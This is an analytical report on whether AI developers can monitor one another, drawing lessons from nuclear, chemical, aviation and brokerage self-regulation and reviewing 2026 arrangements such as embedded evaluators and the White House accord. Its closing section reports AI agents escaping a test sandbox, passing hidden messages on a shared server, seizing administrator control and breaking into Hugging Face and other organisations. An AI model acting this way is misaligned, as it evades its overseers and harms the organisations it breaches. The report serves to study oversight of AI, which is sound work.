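In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

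Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing waste but could choose how much and where. King and Lenox point out that a plan to use less office paper might have qualified. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

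King and Lenox tested whether members' emissions improved faster than other companies'. They used 1987 to 1996 data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, taken from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions. They weighted emissions by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size making similar products.

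The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, but they also polluted more for their size and type. A company with a poor record may have more to gain from a respected label, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. After 1990, members' relative emissions improved more slowly than non-members'. The difference was small but statistically significant, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where a typical year-to-year change was about 0.4.

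In a second test, the average non-member cut its emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after the programme began than before, while the average member cut its emissions only about 2 points faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have reported progress that had little to do with Responsible Care.

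This does not prove that joining made companies worse. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record, the difference in relative improvement was no longer significant, though that test depends on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. There is stronger evidence that the programme did not make members improve faster than non-members.

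Self-regulation may, however, reduce accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to separate the effect of membership from differences between companies that join and those that don't. By one method, membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. By another, it prevented only 0.66, which would be a reduction of about 15% from the same starting rate. The first method also gives a reduction of 5.75 for accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes. That is hard to reconcile with the smaller reduction for accidents of all kinds, and is a reason to treat the higher estimates with caution.

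If Responsible Care did reduce accidents but not emissions, one explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas emissions mostly harm other people. Companies would then have used the advice that served their own interests. Members of an AI coalition could likewise be quick to fix faults that annoy their own customers and neglect those that mostly harm outsiders.

The association had already begun to change the programme when the press reported the criticism. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman replied that the association had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. According to Quality Digest, the new version of Responsible Care required members to have outside auditors certify them at their headquarters and plants, and to report performance data for publication. Certification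 became mandatory from 2005.

Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members of a voluntary programme with other companies at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Neither result rules out a small improvement. The auditors certified management systems, and a company can have excellent procedures for setting targets and still choose easy ones. An auditor that checks whether an AI developer has an incident-reporting policy might similarly miss that the developer reports almost nothing.

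### Aviation: reports to a neutral intermediary

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood air traffic control and hit a mountain on the way to Dulles airport near Washington. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). The United pilots told their company, but it had no channel for warning other airlines.

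The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975 but recognised that pilots would not trust an agency that could punish them. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, to collect the reports, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976. NASA runs it with FAA funding.

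The system relies on the people involved to report incidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report their own mistakes or those they saw someone else make, so an airline can't keep an incident out of the system simply by staying silent. A monitoring coalition would have the same advantage if it accepted reports from developers' employees as well as from the companies.

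A regulation quoted by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns about a violation some other way, it may still record a finding against the pilot, but it will waive the penalty if the violation was unintentional and the pilot had not committed another in the previous five years. The pilot must also have sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

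These conditions avoid some of the problems with leniency discussed earlier. A pilot who hides a mistake for months can't claim the waiver once investigators get close, and a pilot who makes repeated mistakes can't count on it every time. It also doesn't matter who reports first, so two pilots in the same cockpit have no reason to race or blame each other.

The system had received more than two million reports by August 2023, and about 100,000 arrived each year before the pandemic (NASA, 2023). NASA screens them for urgent hazards and warns whoever can fix the problem. By 2017 it had issued more than 6,350 alerts from about 1.5 million reports (NASA, 2017), or roughly one for every 230 reports. A coalition that encouraged reporting on this scale would need staff to read all the reports.

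The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe flying is. Suppose pilots have 1,000 near misses in one year and report 10% of them, then have 800 the next year and report 20%. Reports rise from 100 to 160 even though near misses fall by a fifth. The reporting rate may change for reasons unrelated to safety. Pilots often file a report to qualify for the waiver, as AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* notes, so they may be more likely to report a mistake that the FAA could discover.

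Automatic monitoring can change the reporting rate too. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference entry, describes airlines' programmes for analysing flight data, which often encourage crews to report to their own airline when the software flags an event. The entry cautions against statistical claims based only on the number of ASRS reports. The system also couldn't measure accident rates, even with complete reporting, because it excludes accidents.

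For the same reasons, the report counts can't show how many accidents the system has prevented. The best evidence for the system is specific hazards that others fixed after someone reported them. An AI coalition could collect reports in the same way to find new kinds of fault. But to estimate how common a fault is, it would need to check a random sample of all logs, reported or not.

### Stockbrokers: compulsory membership and fines

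The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), reportedly a model for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, has much stronger powers than the other three schemes. It is a private organisation that regulates about 3,300 brokerage firms and more than 600,000 brokers, and the firms pay most of its costs. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. In the earlier example of six developers, F could stay out and still benefit from the others' monitoring, but a brokerage firm that refuses to join FINRA generally has to leave the business.

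FINRA's staff examine firms and search trading data for suspicious patterns. Firms must also report certain violations and disciplinary actions of their own to FINRA within 30 days. The public can look up a broker's record, including many customer complaints, in a free database called BrokerCheck. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel firms and brokers. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed, and also ordered it to pay customers about $13 million. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year.

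The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, oversees FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against FINRA's penalties and can discipline FINRA itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. So expulsion, FINRA's most severe penalty, depends on SEC review, even though FINRA's own staff bring the case.

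Because BrokerCheck is public, outsiders can study how well this works. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used its records for every US financial adviser between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms with worse misconduct records. Discipline by one member firm therefore had less effect because another was willing to hire the offender.

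The records are incomplete because brokers can ask arbitrators to remove complaints from the database. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, found that brokers whose requests succeeded were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Many of the deleted complaints would apparently have been useful warnings. A coalition that lets members clear their records needs to keep the originals, if only to check later whether the clearances were justified.

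FINRA has also failed to act on warnings. Between 2003 and 2005, its predecessor received credible tips from at least five sources that certificates of deposit sold by the financier Allen Stanford might be a fraud, according to a review that FINRA commissioned in 2009. Investigators hesitated partly because the certificates came from an offshore bank and might not have counted as securities, which would have put them outside its remit. Stanford's scheme, worth about $7 billion, continued until 2009. An AI coalition could face the same difficulty if its rules cover only released models and a member reports something that happened in training.

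The evidence shows that broker misconduct persists despite compulsory FINRA membership and fines. It doesn't show how much worse misconduct would be without them, because no study can compare today's brokers with similar ones who aren't overseen by a body like FINRA.

### What separates the stronger cases

| | Nuclear (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care) | Aviation (ASRS) | Brokers (FINRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
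| **Who detects** | Visiting inspectors | Members themselves, with outside auditors from 2005 | Anyone involved in an incident | Examiners, trading data, firms and customers |
| **Who sees the result** | Member companies and insurers, and the regulator in some cases | The association, later also the public | NASA, then the public without names | The public, in most cases |
| **What happens to violators** | Peer pressure, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | Little more than peer pressure | A waived penalty if they report promptly | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
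| **Outcome data** | Large improvement, no comparison group | No visible gain on emissions, conflicting results on accidents | Many hazards reported, no accident rate | Misconduct persists, no comparison group |

INPO and Responsible Care make the most useful comparison. Both followed a disaster, had boards of industry executives, and relied on companies' fear that one member's accident would hurt them all. King and Lenox think that INPO did better because "informed outsiders" could judge a plant's performance and had the power to punish it. At first, Responsible Care had no outsiders who could do either. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King also lists outside pressure and impartial evaluation among the features that effective programmes share.

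Other differences between the two industries could also explain the result. King and Lenox note that INPO had fewer members and that regulation limited competition between them. A utility with a local monopoly lost few customers when a rival saw its poor rating. AI developers are also few, but they compete far more fiercely, so they may be much less willing to show one another their worst results.

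Nuclear companies were also protecting themselves from a physical danger that could close their plants, whereas chemical companies were mainly protecting a shared reputation. A trade association can protect a reputation by changing public opinion without changing what its members do. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found a related conflict of interest at the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for oil drilling while lobbying against regulation. Industry representatives told the commission that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost any company could meet. This conflict is a reason to keep an AI coalition's monitoring separate from any organisation that lobbies for the coalition's members.

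The commission also compared offshore oil and gas in US and European waters, where fewer of these differences apply. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters, even though many of the same companies worked in both. The commission concluded that culture and regulation mattered more than anything inherent in the business. Different wells and sea conditions may explain part of the gap, but differences between the companies can't explain much of it.

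Outside checks alone do not seem to be enough. Responsible Care introduced them along with a new management system and public reporting of performance data, so the studies can't fully isolate the effect of certification. But even with all these changes, members' emissions and accidents did not visibly improve compared with other companies'. Inspectors probably need to measure results instead of procedures, and poor results need to have consequences. Davis-Besse and Stanford show that even a regulator with real power may hesitate to use it.

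Four cases can't establish which of these features matter most, because the features vary together. The evidence is also uneven. Economists could test Responsible Care because the government published every plant's emissions, and could test FINRA because BrokerCheck is public. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the plants it rated highly were safer, or whether its inspections made them safer. Its better reputation may come partly from having avoided that test. An AI coalition could keep its members' ratings private and still let independent researchers compare the ratings with what later went wrong.

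## What AI developers have shared and tested together

Since 2025, AI developers have agreed to share some warnings, tested one another's models and begun to give outside evaluators access. None of these arrangements is as well established as INPO or the aviation reporting system. The participating companies differ between arrangements, and most of the agreements do not specify what happens to a company that breaks them.

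### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).
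- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share who is behind an attack and how it works.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Most of these examples involve people attacking or misusing a model. Suppose developer E's coding agent copies a customer's passwords without anyone telling it to. E could report this as a flaw that compromises safety, or as a worrying kind of autonomy. But no category explicitly covers misconduct by a member's own agents, so E could also argue that it has nothing to report.

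The agreement restricts what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. If one developer shares a jailbreak, another may test its own models against it or improve its filters. Using the report to win over the first developer's customers is not on the list, which should make developers less reluctant to share. However, the brief gives no penalty for members that misuse reports or that read others' warnings and contribute nothing.

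The agreement also does not describe any vote. Each company that receives a warning decides for itself how to respond. The agreement therefore covers the first two steps of joint monitoring, detection and reporting, but not the joint finding or the common response.

The Frontier Model Forum has described the results only in general terms. Its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared the information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used it to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose. In May the Forum called the first year's results promising and credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

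Neither document gives any figures. Outsiders can't tell how many warnings members shared, whether all six contributed, how quickly a warning reached the others, or which faults anyone fixed as a result. Their only evidence that the exchange works is the word of the Forum, which runs it. A total would not prove much by itself, as with the aviation system's two million reports. A few examples of warnings and the repairs that followed would be more useful, and the Forum could publish them once the repairs had made the faults harmless.

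According to press reports, members also tell one another about attempts to copy their models through *distillation*, in which a rival collects large numbers of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. The Forum's published descriptions do not mention distillation, but such attempts might count as threats if they involve fake accounts or other unauthorised access. Even if the reports are correct, they provide little evidence about whether members would disclose their own faults, because a developer that reports an attempt to copy its model is the victim and its report does not embarrass anyone in the group.

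In much of the May brief, the Forum argues for keeping voluntary sharing separate from any incident reports the law requires. It expects that companies would "rationally limit what they share" if sharing a warning with other developers also triggered a duty to report it to a regulator. The Forum wants compulsory reports only for clearly defined incidents, with deadlines that allow thorough analysis, and would leave most near misses to voluntary channels.

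In the aviation system, pilots were willing to report to NASA because it could not punish them, which supports part of this argument. But the Forum's members would also have to file the compulsory reports, so they benefit from keeping those reports few and slow. While one developer completes its analysis, others may have the same fault without knowing it. A rule could require a short notice immediately and the analysis later.

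The Forum announced in February that it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Sharing with them would protect more users but give those developers less reason to join, as in the earlier example where outsiders received the full benefit of monitoring without contributing to it.

### Testing one another's models

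In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. Each gave the other access through its API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, and relaxed some of the models' usual safeguards. The two companies published their results at the same time in August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated situations where the models could misbehave. It found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's, showed some *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user.

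OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at following the developer's instructions when these conflicted with a user's request, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models refused less often and made more mistakes.

The exercise shows that two close competitors can publish unflattering results about each other, and about themselves, without the arrangement immediately breaking down. It had an advantage over a panel of AI judges, because each company chose tests that the other might not have thought of. But the companies tested only models that were already on the market, they did not use a common set of tests or agree on a joint finding, and neither had promised to change anything in response.

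Access also depended on each company's goodwill. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging a breach of terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said this was unrelated to the joint testing. Still, a company that can withdraw access over a commercial dispute could also do so when a tester is about to find a serious problem.

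A contract could prevent this, and the two companies appear to have come close to signing one on mutual testing, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, describes the terms that the companies and their lawyers discussed earlier in 2026. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's released models, but not its unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to retain the other's data.

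There is no public evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the deal to test each other's AI. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, published on an investment site, that the companies quietly dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage, but Wallstreetcn's headline describes them as still in talks. The original report's word "neared" fits either account, so it is unclear whether they abandoned the deal or left it unfinished.

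Even a signed contract would have left a large gap, because it covered only released models. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks come from models a company uses internally, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. A tester at a rival company, sending requests through an API, sees none of this. Apollo does this kind of work and so gains if companies accept its argument, but the July incident does support it.

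### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon promised the same. These *embedded evaluators* would have roughly the same access as an employee. They could observe training, speak with staff and examine how each company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

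Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead it. Anthropic has also discussed trials with nonprofit organisations that would use their own funding. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems not to meet that standard, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A critical report might put much more of Accenture's revenue at risk than the evaluation brings in.

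The companies and the evaluators then disagreed about who controls the reports. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

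Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. If Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as new, Faculty would have less control over its reports. OpenAI replied that it doesn't ask to approve the full text of reports but does redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

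Redaction is hard to police because the same facts may be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. If evaluators can say that something is missing, readers at least know that the report is incomplete.

One measure under discussion would stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This protects secrets, but it conflicts with having a mutual auditor for all developers. The auditor could use separate teams and let only a small group compare their findings. That group would still know something about every company's systems, which is what the companies want to avoid.

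### What OpenAI's four assessors can see

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said they would receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and *checkpoints* (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), depending on the task. Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Most of the limits in the table come from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

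| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
| METR | Alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results | A narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
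| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site. OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined. The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

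Aviation workers face no such restriction and can report to NASA without asking their employer. OpenAI engineers with awkward information might well stay silent, and Apollo would not know which of them to ask for.

The four assessors also provide only a limited check on one another because they mostly examine different questions. If Transluce overlooks a weakness in OpenAI's tests, none of the others is responsible for finding it. Apollo and METR may overlap, since both look at how models behave during training and whether OpenAI would catch misconduct. OpenAI could give both teams some of the same logs to test how much they miss.

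Wanting to be invited back may also influence an evaluator's findings. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days over three visits at OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express reports that they stood by their findings and said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed because of OpenAI's feedback. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Few evaluators would be obliged to disclose such pressure.

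Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers a partial remedy by allowing Apollo to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI blocks an important interview, Apollo might be able to say so even if it can't say what it hoped to learn. The value of this right will depend on how specific the explanations can be.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger quoted earlier as thezvi, welcomes the programme and OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI calls the November agreements a first phase, so it may still keep the pledge. So far, OpenAI has faced public criticism for the narrower terms but no other penalty, which other developers considering a similar promise will have noticed.

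### A standards body without a regulator

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be a permanent body for joint monitoring. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the three had already been working together on safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026).

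Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. Unnamed sources told The Information that by late September the companies were going ahead without it and hoped to launch the authority at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Only a news aggregator carried claims in early October that the authority had already launched, so it is safer to treat it as a plan.

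Without government backing, the body could copy only part of FINRA, the organisation it is based on. It could write standards, examine its members and, if they agreed by contract, fine them. It could not force developers to join or stop an expelled developer from selling its models. The effect of expulsion would depend on whether customers, insurers or the remaining members refused to deal with that developer, and competition law may limit what the members can do together.

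The companies have not publicly settled how they would enforce the standards, or whether the standards would cover models in training as well as released ones. The question of coverage may matter more. Standards that cover only released models would miss the kind of incident that led to the plan, but extending them to training would require members to open their most valuable work to inspection. A developer that doesn't want such inspection could support the body and still argue for limiting the standards to released models.

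The dispute over embedded evaluators gives reasons both for and against the plan. Some experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards or legislation, developers could dictate how evaluators examine their systems. A common standard for access and publication would stop OpenAI from offering each assessor different terms. But if the three largest developers write the standard, they will still dictate the terms jointly. Smaller developers would have another reason to be suspicious, because a standard that requires a large safety department is easier for Google to meet than for a start-up.

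### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, from a conservative news site, quotes much of the one-page text. Each company is to set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
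2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Under these four layers, each company monitors itself and pays someone to check. None of the layers requires a company to tell the other signatories what it has detected. The companies' only joint commitment in the accord is to meet and "establish standards and best practices", so the accord is closer to six separate promises than to a monitoring coalition.

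The accord is not legally binding either. It contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and names no auditors, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The article still finds value in the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls, and it notes that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step.

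On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of the promises, after officials met the signatories. CNA and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, both quote the White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
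| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor the alignment of their models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These promises vary in strength. Hiring an auditor is easy to verify because the company can name the auditor. A roadmap may commit a company to very little, and a company that only aims to hold a board meeting does not break its promise if it never holds one. The "minimum" standards are internal to each company, so all six could be different. The accord has no penalties, so a company that misses a deadline mainly risks embarrassment and perhaps stricter treatment from the government later.

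The auditors' task also resembles certification under Responsible Care, for which studies found no clear benefit. An auditor who checks that controls work "as intended" may approve a control that meets that standard but catches very little. The accord doesn't require auditors to test the controls with planted episodes of unsafe behaviour, though companies are free to allow this.

OpenAI says its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, and points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge in that context. If a company can satisfy the accord with less access than it had promised earlier, the accord may lower what people expect of the company.

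### The Paris call

On 9 November, six weeks after the accord, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups.

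The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include test results and methods. The repository could give outsiders results they can compare, which the Frontier Model Forum has not done. But if each developer decides for itself which findings are sensitive, the most worrying ones may never reach the repository.

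ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) has the fullest account of the other promises. Signatories are to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cases where people may have lost control of an AI system. They will also study whether to create a special international mechanism for this. Developers promised to publish the known risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and set up ways to shut them down.

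Governments plan to open secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. An engineer who can't speak freely to an embedded evaluator could report to a government instead. These channels might improve detection more than the rest of the declaration, because they would not depend on the employer's willingness to report.

The declaration has few means of making anyone comply. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, and it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is unclear how the signatories will enforce it. The official copies also differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy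 leaves it out. Nothing published explains the difference, and the omission may be accidental.

Several countries took part in the discussions without signing, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which sent its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. China did not sign either. The declaration remains open, so more countries may sign.

### Who is in and who is out

The table shows which companies are in each of the four group arrangements as of early December 2026. "Planned" means the company is helping to set up the Standards Authority, which has no confirmed members yet.

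| Company | Forum agreement | Standards Authority | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In | Planned | In | In |
| OpenAI | In | Planned | In | In |
| Google | In | Planned | In | Out |
| Meta | In | Out | In | Out |
| Microsoft | In | Out | Out | In |
| Amazon | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Nvidia | Out | Out | In | Out |
| xAI | Out | Out | In | Out |
| Hugging Face | Out | Out | Out | In |
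| Mistral AI | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Cohere | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Out | Out | Out | In |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column. They are also the two companies that tested each other's models in 2025 and pledged to admit embedded evaluators the following year. The table doesn't show whether they took part out of concern about safety, to influence the rules, or because of the attention that followed incidents involving their own agents.

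The two most demanding projects have the fewest participants. Mutual testing involved two companies and the Standards Authority has three founders, while ten companies signed a declaration with no visible means of enforcement. This fits the models in which demanding cooperation attracts only a few members. It also fits the simpler explanation that difficult agreements are easier to negotiate in a small group and might expand later, as the Forum hopes its information sharing will.

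The gaps in membership affect who can receive a warning. xAI signed the accord but is not a member of the Forum, so it has no access to the Forum's exchange unless the planned trial with non-members includes it. The same is true of Hugging Face, although it was the target of the July attack and had evidence that the attacker's developer needed. Amazon and Microsoft, both cloud providers, can receive the Forum's warnings, but neither has signed the accord. No Chinese developer belongs to any of the four. If Chinese and American models share a fault, developers in one country could therefore know about it for months before those in the other learnt of it from a public report or an accident.

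## Agent incidents of 2026 as a test of pooled detection

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all learnt that their AI models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The dates show how long each warning took to reach the people who could use it, although many of the dates come from the developers' own accounts. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts discussed below.

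| Incident | When it happened | Detection | Notice to the victim | Notice to other developers before publication | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 20 July | None known | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, 11 August | 10 September | None known | 24 September (Australian government) |
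| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, but one could not be reached | Late July, through the contractor Irregular | 30 July |
| OpenAI model breaches a website in an Irregular test | May | Irregular told OpenAI in late July | – | None known | 4 August |
| Meta model breaches another company | May | Irregular told Meta in late July | – | None known | 5 August |
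| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | Irregular told Google in late July | – | None known | 18 September |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on hacking tasks in a test environment that was meant to keep them off the internet. An internal team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving one another messages on a shared server and getting online, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's technical report describes two later alerts. After the first, on 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and found the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the second, on 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew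 about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back online the next day.

OpenAI had three warnings in six weeks, but the leaders handling the third did not know about the message board that the first two had revealed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed these signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response. A coalition can't easily make up for such a failure, because a developer is unlikely to report a warning whose importance it hasn't recognised.

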